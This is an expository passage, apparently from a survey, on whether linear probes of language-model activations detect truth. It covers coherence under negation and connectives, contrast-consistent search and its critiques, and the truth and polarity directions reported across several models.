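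| Sentence | Reading | Required | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| not A | 0 | 0 | yes |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | yes |
| A and not B | 0 | 0 | yes |
| A or B | 1 | 1 | yes |
| A or not B | 0 | 1 | no |
| It is not the case that (not A) | 0 | 1 | no |

The feature "contains no 'not'" is always right about conjunction, since "A and B" lacks the word "not" exactly when both of its parts do. Researchers who tested only conjunctions and single negations would never find an error, however many sentences they used. The feature fails on "A or not B", which should get 1 because A gets 1, and on double negation, where adding a second "not" should restore the original value. The opposite feature, "contains a 'not'", is always right about "or" but fails on "A and not B", which gets 1 although A gets 0.

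With ordinary labelled data, checking accuracy would expose both features, because affirmative sentences are often false. They are a bigger problem when researchers use consistency under negation to find the probe, as in contrast-consistent search.

Likelihood and "contains no 'not'" fail for a similar reason. A feature of the wording tends to respond to a word in the same way wherever the word appears. But in a coherent set of readings, adding "not" to a sentence must lower a high reading and raise a low one, and "and" and "or" must have different effects when one part is true and the other is false. These two examples make the premise plausible, but they can't show how many features in an actual language model would fail.

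Properties that are not features of the wording can also satisfy coherence. Suppose a model keeps track of some property of atomic sentences other than truth and combines it according to the truth tables. A probe that detects this property will be exactly as coherent as one that detects truth. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that "too many structures" satisfy coherence, and give being believed by most Westerners as an example. This is compatible with Burns and colleagues' claim that few features do, because Herrmann and Levinstein are counting structures that could satisfy the laws, while Burns and colleagues are estimating which features a language model is likely to contain. To tell whether few features in actual models satisfy coherence, we would need to know which of the possible structures models compute.

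### How far a pass should shift the odds

The strength of the argument depends on how likely coherent readings are under each explanation. Suppose a researcher thinks the probe might detect truth, a surface feature, or a coherent rival (a property other than truth that obeys the same laws). The figures below are invented for illustration. If the probe passes the coherence test, the researcher multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the chance of passing under that explanation, then divides by the sum of the three products, which is 0.5. If the probe fails, the researcher uses the chance of failing instead.

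| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of passing | Product | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Surface feature | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Coherent rival | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Passing the test lowers the probability of the surface feature from 0.4 to 0.04. Truth also started at 0.4 and is now 16 times as probable as the surface feature. But truth is still twice as probable as the coherent rival, as it was before the test, because the probe was equally likely to pass under either explanation.

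Further tests of the same kind don't help distinguish truth from the coherent rival. If the probe passes a second, independent test with the same chances, the probability of the surface feature falls to about 0.003, but the probability of truth rises only from 0.64 to 0.66. More passes can't raise it above two thirds, because the remaining third stays with the coherent rival.

Disagreement about how many coherent structures exist should therefore mainly affect the starting probabilities. Someone who shares Herrmann and Levinstein's worry might give 0.2 to truth and 0.4 to a coherent rival. If the probe passes, those probabilities would rise to 0.32 and 0.64. This person and the first researcher would agree that the probe isn't detecting a surface feature but still disagree about whether it detects truth.

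If models often fail to combine what they know, the chance of passing might be only 0.4 for both truth and the coherent rival. With that value in the same calculation, a pass still lowers the probability of the surface feature from 0.4 to about 0.08 and raises that of truth to about 0.62, almost as high as before. A failure lowers the probability of truth from 0.4 to only 0.32, compared with 0.16 before. Doubts about whether models combine the parts of a sentence therefore weaken the case against a probe that fails much more than the case for one that passes.

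### Why untrained compounds count for more

The figure of 0.05 assumes that training did not push the probe's readings towards coherence. If researchers train a probe on compound sentences labelled true or false, the labels follow the truth tables, so training makes the readings more coherent whatever the probe detects. A linear probe with thousands of weights can draw on many features, so it might use one pattern that correlates with truth in "and" sentences and an unrelated pattern that correlates with truth in "or" sentences. Its readings on new sentences of the same kinds could then be largely coherent even if nothing in the model represented truth in general.

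Suppose such training raises the surface feature's chance of passing from 0.05 to 0.5. With the original starting probabilities, a pass lowers the probability of the surface feature only from 0.4 to 0.29 and raises the probability of truth only to 0.47.

Researchers can instead train the probe on atomic sentences and then apply it unchanged to sentences with "and" and "or". This training gives the probe no information about what those words do. If its readings for "Paris is in France and Rome is in Peru" and "Paris is in France or Rome is in Peru" still differ as the truth tables require, and do so across many such pairs, the pattern most likely comes from the model's own processing.

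The same caution applies to probes that researchers train to be consistent. If training rewards a probe for giving opposite readings for a sentence and its negation, it will almost certainly do so on sentences like those in the training data, so those readings are weak evidence of what the probe has found.

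## Coherence imposed by training: contrast-consistent search

In contrast-consistent search (CCS), Burns and colleagues used negation consistency to find a probe rather than to test one. The method needs no labels, so it could in principle reveal what a model represents as true on questions that people can't answer reliably.

### Contrast pairs and normalisation

CCS starts from a set of yes/no questions. Researchers turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". These form a contrast pair, written x+ and x−, and exactly one gives the correct answer. For film reviews, the two texts end in "positive" and "negative". The researchers run both texts through the model and record the activation at the last token of each.

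The two activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is correct and the other isn't. A probe could easily meet the requirement that its two readings be opposite by detecting the last word. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts using their own average.

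Suppose one number in the activation is 10 for a text ending in "Yes" and 0 for a text ending in "No", plus 1 if the answer is correct. "Are cats mammals?" then gives 11 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", while "Is Paris in Japan?" gives 10 and 1. The averages are 10.5 for "Yes" and 0.5 for "No". Subtracting each average from the matching values leaves 0.5 and −0.5 for the question about cats, and −0.5 and 0.5 for the one about Paris. This removes the large difference between "Yes" and "No", and the remaining number is positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones.

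### Two losses that need each other

The probe is linear and turns each normalised activation into a probability p. Training adjusts its weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For each contrast pair, the loss is the sum of two terms:

- consistency loss = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]²,
- confidence loss = [the smaller of p(x+) and p(x−)]².

Contrast-consistent search needs both a consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and a confidence loss, which is zero when at least one of them is 0.

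| p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

A probe could bring the consistency loss to zero by giving every text 0.5, or the confidence loss to zero by giving every text 0, without distinguishing between the texts. The sum of the two losses is zero only if one text in each pair gets 1 and the other gets 0.

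The confidence loss also means that CCS can at best measure yes/no beliefs, not credences. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) points out that a probe can always reduce its loss by moving its outputs from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01, however unsure the language model is.

To answer a question, the trained probe averages p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), and the answer depends on whether the average is above 0.5. The two possible answers can be matched to the two sides of 0.5 in two ways, and Burns and colleagues report the accuracy of the better match, so no CCS probe can score below 50 percent.

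### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models from 2019 to 2021 and on ten datasets covering sentiment, news topics, inference, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), phrased them with about nine prompts, and used 60 percent for training and 40 percent for testing. They trained each probe ten times from random starting weights and kept the run with the lowest loss, so they didn't use labels to choose the probe either.

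Burns and colleagues compared contrast-consistent search with the model's own answer, the label it gave the higher probability. Models are often biased towards one label regardless of the question, so they shifted the threshold until the answers were evenly split, a method they call calibrated zero-shot. They also trained an ordinary probe with labels, as a ceiling. The table gives accuracies in percent. Its fourth column shows a simpler method without a consistency loss, explained below.

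| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Principal component | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Mean | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

The means leave out the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat the models' own answers by 4 percentage points on average, and most of that lead came from T5 and GPT-J. CCS was more than 12 points below the probe trained with labels, so the activations contained a good deal of information about the correct answers that CCS did not find.

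CCS probes also worked on tasks they had not been trained on. Probes trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 percent across datasets, so they are unlikely to have merely learned which label was more common in one dataset. Burns and colleagues also hoped to show that CCS can recover what a model knows even when its output is false, so they put a series of absurdly wrong answers in front of each question. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. But correct answers in the same position had a similar effect on the model, so the drop may have been caused by the unusual prompt rather than the falsehoods.

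### Any yes/no feature can reach zero loss

Burns and colleagues designed the loss on the assumption that few features share the consistency of truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss itself does nothing to favour truth over other features. Their Theorem 1 concerns any feature h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. Define a probe by p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h. Then, for every question,

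- consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0,
- confidence loss = [the smaller of h and 1 − h]² = 0, since one of the two is 0.

The total loss is therefore zero, the lowest possible value, and the probe's answer to each question is simply h.

For example, let h be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 otherwise. The probe then outputs "yes" for "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?", and "no" for "Is Paris in France?". Its two readings for each question are perfectly opposite, so its loss is zero. The loss compares only the two texts within a pair, so all 2^20 (about a million) ways to answer 20 yes-or-no questions have a loss of zero.

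Theorem 1 describes perfect probes, whose readings are exactly 0 or 1. Real probes only approach those values, but Theorem 2 covers them too. For any probe and any way of answering the questions, there is another probe that gives those answers and has the same loss as the original. This second probe matches the original except on questions where the original gives a different answer from the one wanted. On those questions, each of the two readings p is replaced with 1 − p.

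Suppose the original readings are 0.9 and 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. Reversing the readings gives 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency loss is (0.1 − 0.2)², which is again 0.01. But the original confidence loss changes from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards readings near 0 but not readings near 1. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as a flaw and replace the confidence loss with the square of the smallest of p(x+), p(x−), 1 − p(x+) and 1 − p(x−). In the example, this is 0.01 both before and after the reversal. Theorem 2 holds for the corrected loss, which they also use in their experiments.

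Neither theorem shows that a probe of this kind can be linear, or that training would find it. A feature such as "the question has an even number of letters" can in theory have zero loss even if nothing in the model's activations corresponds to it. The feature a probe finds depends on what the activations contain and how training proceeds. The theorems do show that a low loss is not by itself a reason to think a probe has found truth. Experiments are needed to show whether probes find other features in practice.

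### "Banana", "Shed" and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues first added a meaningless word to the texts. They gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews, each followed by a statement that its sentiment was positive or negative. They ended the texts for a random half of the reviews with "Banana" and the rest with "Shed", so both texts in a contrast pair ended in the same word.

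The experiment used 50 probes that differed only in their random starting weights. On the ordinary prompts, CCS was usually good at telling positive reviews from negative ones. When "Banana" or "Shed" was added to each review, its accuracy on sentiment was about 50 percent, and many of the probes instead separated "Banana" reviews from "Shed" reviews with 100 percent accuracy. The activations still contained information about sentiment, and probes trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments.

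A linear probe that only detected the word "Banana" could not have done this, because it would have given both texts in a pair the same output, and the loss for such a pair can't fall below 0.2. The successful probes needed a direction in which the effect of "Banana" reverses when the label changes from "positive" to "negative". Chinchilla's activations evidently contain such a direction, although the word has nothing to do with the review. This is direct evidence against the claim that few features in a language model are consistent in the way truth is, at least for consistency within contrast pairs.

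Real datasets don't contain random words of this kind, so the next experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone agrees with. A randomly chosen sentence, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", followed each review. The CCS probes predicted Alice's opinion, but predicted the review's actual sentiment poorly.

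Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only have detected whether two words were the same, since "positive" or "negative" appears once in Alice's opinion and once in the label. This explanation is simpler than the idea that the probes found the model's representation of Alice's belief, and it fits the results equally well.

In a third version, the prompt asked for the topic of a short text, and worked examples showed that Alice, an anti-capitalist, always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but were fairly accurate on other topics. Matching words can't explain this result, because the prompt never stated Alice's opinion about the text in question. The result did not hold on T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, where the probes stayed accurate on all topics. Probes on that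 model were also less affected by "Banana" and "Shed", and they followed Alice's stated opinion only after it was repeated several times.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested CCS on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, without adding any distracting feature. They varied only the instructions before each question. CCS did poorly with a plain prompt and better with instructions to interpret questions literally and ignore popular myths. Without labels, a researcher would have no principled way to choose between these prompts.

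### How much work the consistency loss does

Burns and colleagues also tested a method with no consistency loss or confidence loss, and it was nearly as accurate as CCS. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, to the difference between the two normalised activations in each contrast pair. They then answered each question according to whether its difference was positive or negative along that direction. This method averaged 70.1 percent, against 71.2 percent for CCS. If consistency led CCS to truth, removing the consistency loss should have lowered accuracy much more.

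CCS and principal component analysis also tend to give the same answers. If two methods are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree on 68 percent of questions (64 percent where both are right and 4 percent where both are wrong). In every case Farquhar and colleagues examined, the two methods agreed more often than they would if their errors were independent. When "Banana" and "Shed" were added to the film reviews, principal component analysis separated the two words too. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that both methods detect whichever feature is most prominent in the activations.

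The simpler method still builds in the opposition between "yes" and "no", because subtracting one activation from the other gives a result that changes sign when the two texts trade places. The contrast pairs therefore already provide much of what the consistency loss was designed to enforce, and the method finds the most prominent of the many consistent features. Burns and colleagues took the simpler method's success as a sign that truth is a prominent feature, which may well be right for their prompts. But that would mean CCS is accurate because truth is prominent, not because of truth's logical structure.

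### Very low loss and chance accuracy

The contrast pairs in these experiments mostly consist of a question or a review with two possible answers. Levinstein and Herrmann tried simple sentences and their negations, which are closer to the logical idea. They took statements about science and companies from Azaria and Mitchell's datasets, paired them with versions containing "not", and trained CCS probes on activations from LLaMA 30b. Across a variety of probes and settings, loss was consistently low, but accuracy ranged only from 50 to 57 percent, and 50 is the lowest score possible.

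They report details for a small neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units.

| Layer (of 60) | Loss | Accuracy | Average reading, affirmative sentences | Average reading, negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

About half of the affirmative sentences were true, so a probe that detected truth should have averaged about 0.5 in both columns. At layers 56 and 60, the probes instead gave nearly every affirmative sentence a reading close to 1 and nearly every negated sentence a reading close to 0, because they had learned to detect negation. At layer 52, the probe had found another feature unrelated to truth, which Levinstein and Herrmann did not identify.

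Normalisation was supposed to prevent the probes from detecting negation, and it largely does so for linear probes. Once both groups of activations have an average of zero, any weighted sum of their numbers also has the same average in both groups, so a linear probe can't place all the affirmative sentences on one side and all the negated ones on the other. But a network with a hidden layer can use other differences between the groups, such as how widely the activations spread. Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that better normalisation might remove these differences too. Even then, truth would not be the only solution left, as the result at layer 52 illustrates.

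LLaMA 30b and GPT-J both generate text one token at a time, and GPT-J had the lowest CCS accuracy of the five models that Burns and colleagues averaged. The type of model may therefore explain part of the difference between the two studies. Either way, accuracy was barely above chance despite a loss of 0.003.

### Later versions of the method

According to Farquhar and colleagues, Fry and colleagues later improved the accuracy of CCS with a different loss, even though the readings clustered around 0.5, which makes them harder to interpret as probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues also cite Roger, who constructed several different probes that all had low loss and high accuracy. Laurito and colleagues proposed a form of normalisation meant to reduce interference from irrelevant features.

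Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, added a test on pairs of statements with opposite meanings, one harmful and one safe, such as "Women are not suited for leadership roles" and "Women excel in leadership roles". They add "Yes" and "No" to each statement, which makes four texts per pair, and train a probe with the ordinary CCS loss. This loss compares only the "Yes" and "No" versions of the same statement, so training does not directly reward consistency between the two opposite statements.

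They measure that consistency in two ways. Let S be the safe statement and H the harmful one. The contradiction index is

p(S, Yes) × p(H, Yes) + p(S, No) × p(H, No).

One measure is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The other, polar consistency, averages the squared difference between p(S, Yes) and p(H, No) and the squared difference between p(S, No) and p(H, Yes). It gets a minus sign if the probe favours one statement on the "Yes" texts and the other on the "No" texts. The ideal value of both measures is 0. A probe that consistently favours harmful statements can score as well as one that consistently favours safe ones.

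Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. In some layers of the larger models, the probe separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75 percent accuracy. Across those layers, the median polar consistency was 0.055 and the median contradiction index was 0.410. A probe that gave every text 0.5 would score 0 and 0.5 respectively. A probe that gave 0.7 to the texts that should be high and 0.3 to the others would have a contradiction index of roughly 0.41, so the typical consistency in these layers was real but modest.

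A control experiment replaced "not" with the meaningless marker "ttt", as in "Women are ttt suited for leadership roles". If the probe's readings depended only on one statement in each pair having an extra word, this replacement should make little difference. In the larger models, it changed polar consistency by 0.274 on average and the contradiction index by 0.322. The two measures differed by only 0.030 and 0.073 between pairs built with "not" and a mixed set that also included reworded pairs. The word "not" was about as common in harmful statements as in safe ones, so the probe could not have told them apart just by detecting it.

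The control makes it likely that the readings depend on the word "not", but it doesn't show that the model applies negation as a logical operation. Many of the pairs are paraphrases rather than strict negations, as the examples in the extended version of the paper (2025) show. Removing "not" from the harmful statement about women leaves something close to the safe one, so a probe that detected offensiveness would lose its signal too. Under the control, the separation disappeared in GPT-2 Large, but a version of DeBERTa trained to recognise hate speech kept much the same pattern with "ttt" as with "not". Harmful and safe are also not the same as false and true. "Men should not show vulnerability" is a claim about values, and even perfect consistency on such claims would not show that the probe had found a representation of truth.

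### What carries over to untrained coherence

CCS probes gave opposite readings for the two statements in a contrast pair whether they tracked truth, negation or the word "Banana". This supports the earlier warning that consistency is weak evidence when training rewards it.

The failures of CCS don't weaken the evidence from consistency that training did not reward. Suppose researchers train a probe on labelled affirmative sentences. If the words "Banana" and "Shed" are scattered among them at random, telling the two apart won't help the probe predict the labels. The probe also can't learn to detect "not" from sentences that never contain the word.

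Two of the results also apply to probes trained with labels. Theorem 1 concerns which readings are consistent, regardless of how the probe was trained, so such a probe could be perfectly consistent under negation and still detect something other than truth. The experiments with Chinchilla show that at least some of the consistent alternatives exist in a real model and can be more prominent than the correct answer. Anyone who initially thought such alternatives unlikely should consider them more likely.

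The experiments provide less evidence about "and" and "or", which the CCS loss does not involve. Readings that track "Banana" satisfy the requirement for a question's two answers, but nothing in the results suggests that the model would combine them correctly in compound sentences. Farquhar and colleagues expect additional consistency requirements to eliminate distractions this crude, but not the beliefs of people the model simulates.

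## Negation as the first test

Besides its results on CCS, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* reports a test of negation using probes that were not trained to be consistent. Levinstein and Herrmann trained the probes on labelled sentences, few of which contained "not", and then tested them on sentences with the word added.

### Probes that score below chance

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe for the 60-layer model LLaMA 30b and added 10,000 sentences about capitals to the original six datasets. For each test topic, they trained ten probes on the other topics and kept the most accurate one. They then made two new datasets, NegFacts and NegCompanies, by negating some of the sentences about scientific facts and companies. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the sentences in each new dataset are true.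 The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Layer (of 60) | Facts | NegFacts | Companies | NegCompanies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 72.2 | 55.5 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 76.6 | 46.0 |
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 74.2 | 43.1 |

If the word "not" had merely confused the probes, they should have scored about 50 percent on the negated sentences, as guessing would, but five of the six results are lower. A score of 37 percent means the readings still carry information about the sentences, but in the wrong direction. Levinstein and Herrmann note that a few of the original sentences, such as "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch", are not clearly true or false, but a few doubtful labels would not push accuracy this far below chance.

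The reversal is incomplete. A probe that ignored "not" would be wrong about a negated sentence whenever it was right about the original, so its accuracy on NegFacts at layer 56 would be about 18 percent. However, accuracy can understate a reversal because it depends on the threshold. Suppose a probe gives 0.4 to every false negated sentence and 0.1 to every true one. The order is backwards, so the AUROC is 0. But every score is below 0.5, so the probe classifies all the sentences as false and is right about half of them.

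Levinstein and Herrmann then added negated sentences to the training data. When they trained probes on all seven affirmative datasets and the 550 sentences in NegCompanies, accuracy on NegFacts rose to between 53 and 60 percent. The corresponding probes for NegCompanies reached 57 to 63 percent. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in even slightly more general settings.

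The second result is weaker evidence than the first. The training data for NegFacts contained more than 16,000 affirmative sentences, so negated sentences made up only about 3 percent of it. A probe could get all of them wrong and still fit the training data well. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more examples of negation would probably produce better probes, although the probes would still depend on sentences that researchers can label.

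### Truth combined with polarity

A probe that gives "Paris is not in France" a high reading may be detecting whether the sentence's content (the claim without "not") is true. The next table shows how this property relates to the truth of the whole sentence.

| Sentence | True? | Contains "not"? | Content holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
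| Paris is not in France | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is the exclusive or of the two before it, so it is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The content holds exactly when an affirmative sentence is true or a negated sentence is false. A probe that detected the content perfectly would therefore have an AUROC of 1 on affirmative sentences and 0 on negated ones.

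Such a probe always gives a sentence and its negation the same reading, which violates negation consistency as badly as possible. A probe that satisfies negation consistency would still satisfy it if every reading were reversed.

Several simpler properties are also insensitive to "not". "Paris" and "France" are closely associated with or without the word between them. The probability of a text behaves similarly. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country. Marks and Tegmark found that the probability this model assigns to a sentence has a strong positive correlation with truth on affirmative sentences about cities and Spanish translations, but the correlation is −0.63 on the negated city sentences and −0.89 on the negated translations.

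Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to tell likely from unlikely endings in passages that made no factual claims. These probes were accurate on affirmative Spanish translations but worse than chance on datasets where probable sentences tend to be false. Success on negated sentences is therefore good evidence that a probe is detecting more than association or likelihood.

If the probe is linear, success also says something about the model. Suppose an activation contains only two relevant numbers: c, which is 1 if the content holds and 0 if it does not, and n, which is 1 if the sentence contains "not" and 0 otherwise. A linear probe computes a·c + b·n + k and classifies the sentence as true if the result is positive. To get all four kinds of sentence right, it needs

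- a + k > 0 for "Paris is in France",
- b + k > 0 for "Paris is not in Japan",
- k < 0 for "Paris is in Japan",
- a + b + k < 0 for "Paris is not in France".

Adding the first two conditions gives a + b + 2k > 0, while adding the last two gives a + b + 2k < 0. No choice of weights satisfies both. So if a linear probe works on both affirmative and negated sentences, the model must already have combined content and polarity, because the probe can't do that by itself.

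However, models seem to combine features even when they have no obvious reason to. In Chinchilla, the direction that separated "Banana" from "Shed" was such a combination, because it depended on both the added word and the label. In LLaMA-2-13B, a linear probe can recover with almost perfect accuracy the exclusive or of whether a statement starts with "Alice:" or "Bob:" and whether it contains "not". After the model's weights are shuffled, a probe can still recover each feature but not their exclusive or, so the combination depends on what the model learned in training. It is unclear why trained models represent such combinations.

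A model may have one direction for truth and another for content, and a probe trained only on statements without "not" could learn either. Even a direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements may be a by-product of other computations, and the model may never use it to judge truth.

### Why affirmative sentences can mislead a probe

A probe trained only on affirmative sentences is likely to use both directions. Suppose the first number in each activation is positive for true sentences and negative for false ones, and the second is positive if the content holds and negative if not. On affirmative sentences, the two numbers always have the same sign. The table shows the results of applying the probe to "Paris is not in France" for different sizes of the two numbers. As before, the probe's weights are the difference between the true and false averages.

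| Size of the truth number | Size of the content number | Weights | Activation | Weighted sum | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (2, 4) | (−1, 2) | 6 | true (wrong) |
| 1 | 1 | (2, 2) | (−1, 1) | 0 | undecided |
| 2 | 1 | (4, 2) | (−2, 1) | −6 | false (right) |

The model represents truth perfectly in all three rows, and all three probes are perfect on affirmative sentences. Their results on negated sentences depend only on which number is larger.

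### Two directions for true and false

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that real activations have roughly this structure. They used sentences on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, and negated each sentence by inserting "not". They approximated the activation of a sentence as

μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here τ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, p is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one, and μ is the average activation for a given topic and polarity. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both polarities. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true for affirmative sentences and from true to false for negated ones. Since τ·p is 1 exactly when the content holds, t_P is the content direction from the example above.

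Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions to labelled affirmative and negated sentences. In layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false sentences with an AUROC of 0.98. When they tested on a topic left out of the training data, the AUROC for t_G was close to 1 on both affirmative and negated sentences. For t_P, it was close to 1 on affirmative sentences and close to 0 on negated ones.

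The formula explains why probes trained on affirmative sentences fail. The average true activation minus the average false one is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative sentences and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. A probe that uses the first difference as its weights will, on average, score true negated sentences above false ones by

2(t_G + t_P) · 2(t_G − t_P) = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²),

where |t_G| and |t_P| are the lengths of the two directions. This gap is positive if t_G is longer, zero if the lengths are equal and negative if t_P is longer. Other training methods give somewhat different weights, but they face the same problem, since affirmative sentences never separate the two directions.

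To check whether two directions are enough, Bürger and colleagues averaged the activations for the true sentences and the false sentences separately in each dataset, then applied principal component analysis to the averages. The first two components accounted for more than 60 percent of the variation and closely matched t_G and t_P. They accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in the raw activations, so most of the variation between sentences is unrelated to either direction. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-27B, LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B. They caution that other kinds of sentence could reveal further directions.

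The numerical comparisons "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" and "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-seven" have opposite truth values, like a sentence and its negation. In LLaMA3-8B, true and false comparisons separated along t_G but not along t_P, for both "larger" and "smaller". Bürger and colleagues take this to mean that the model does not always classify a sentence internally as affirmative or negated.

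### High scores and consistent pairs

An AUROC of 1 on affirmative sentences and on negated ones does not guarantee that a sentence and its negation get opposite readings. AUROC compares true sentences with false ones inside each group, whereas negation consistency compares a sentence in one group with its partner in the other. Suppose a probe gives these readings:

| Sentence | Reading |
|---|---|
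| Paris is in France | 0.9 |
| Paris is in Japan | 0.2 |
| Paris is not in France | 0.1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 0.4 |

The true sentence scores higher within each polarity, but the probe classifies both sentences about Japan as false. Bürger and colleagues found a similar error in a classifier they built from t_G. In one test, it misclassified roughly 200 sentences about cities, all of them false, such as "The city of Bijie is in Indonesia". The direction separated true from false sentences about cities perfectly, so the errors came from a misplaced threshold. Because affirmative and negated sentences need slightly different thresholds, the classifier also uses a separate direction that distinguishes the two polarities.

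Accuracy at a fixed threshold gives more information about pairs, because a probe that is right about both sentences in a pair gives them opposite readings. On topics missing from its training data, the classifier was right 93.9 percent of the time on average, and an ordinary linear probe trained on the same sentences was right 94.6 percent of the time. With the classifier's average error rate of 6.1 percent, at most about 12 percent of the pairs can contain an error, so at least about 88 percent must be consistent.

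These results are much better than Levinstein and Herrmann's, but the probes were trained on equal numbers of labelled affirmative and negated sentences. Training therefore rewarded them for reversing their readings when "not" appeared, although the training topics differed from the test topics. Marks and Tegmark had already found that adding negated city sentences to a probe's training data made the probe more accurate on other datasets, mainly by improving its accuracy on negated Spanish translations. Such results show that there is a direction that separates true from false in both affirmative and negated sentences, and that it carries over to new topics. Probes trained only on affirmative sentences can test whether the direction they find still separates true from false when "not" is added.

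### How the result changes from layer to layer

Marks and Tegmark compared sentences about cities with their negations at different layers of LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, true and false sentences separated in opposite directions in the two datasets. At layer 12 the two directions were roughly at right angles, and in later layers they aligned. The formula of Bürger and colleagues predicts the same pattern if t_P is longer than t_G in early layers and shorter in later ones. The formula's directions for the two datasets, t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P, are at right angles exactly when t_G and t_P have the same length. Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers represent something like close association, and that later layers compute a more abstract property that correlates with truth in both datasets.

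Poulis and colleagues measured this change in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their probes were almost perfect on affirmative sentences about cities from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 at layers 4 to 10, an almost complete reversal, but in the middle layers they worked well on both.

They also calculated how much of the truth-related variation in the activations t_P and t_G each explained. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of it and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about a third, and by the middle layers t_G explained more than t_P. This agrees with the calculation above, in which the longer direction determines the result. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture in *Truth is Universal* reflects a transition at the layer Bürger and colleagues chose, rather than a universal property of truth directions.

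The early-layer probes rank negated sentences backwards, so they must detect something about the content, such as whether the city and the country belong together. Poulis and colleagues describe these probes as mainly capturing polarity, but a probe that detected only the presence of "not" would have an AUROC of 0.5 on a set of negated sentences, since all of them contain the word. The probes' scores therefore reflect knowledge about geography but don't reverse, as they should, when a sentence is negated.

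Poulis and colleagues found that instructing the model to judge whether a sentence is correct changed the truth directions considerably and could improve how well probes carried over to other tasks that involve recalling facts. This fits Burns and colleagues' caution that a model may not evaluate a sentence even when it is able to.

### How the result changes from model to model

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao and colleagues dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion, arguing that the inconsistency lies in the language model rather than the probe. To test this, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative sentences and tested them on the negations of the same sentences, so the test required no new factual knowledge. Three of the probes were linear, and the fourth was a small network like Azaria and Mitchell's. The researchers counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above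 0.5.

| Model | Topics passed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 |
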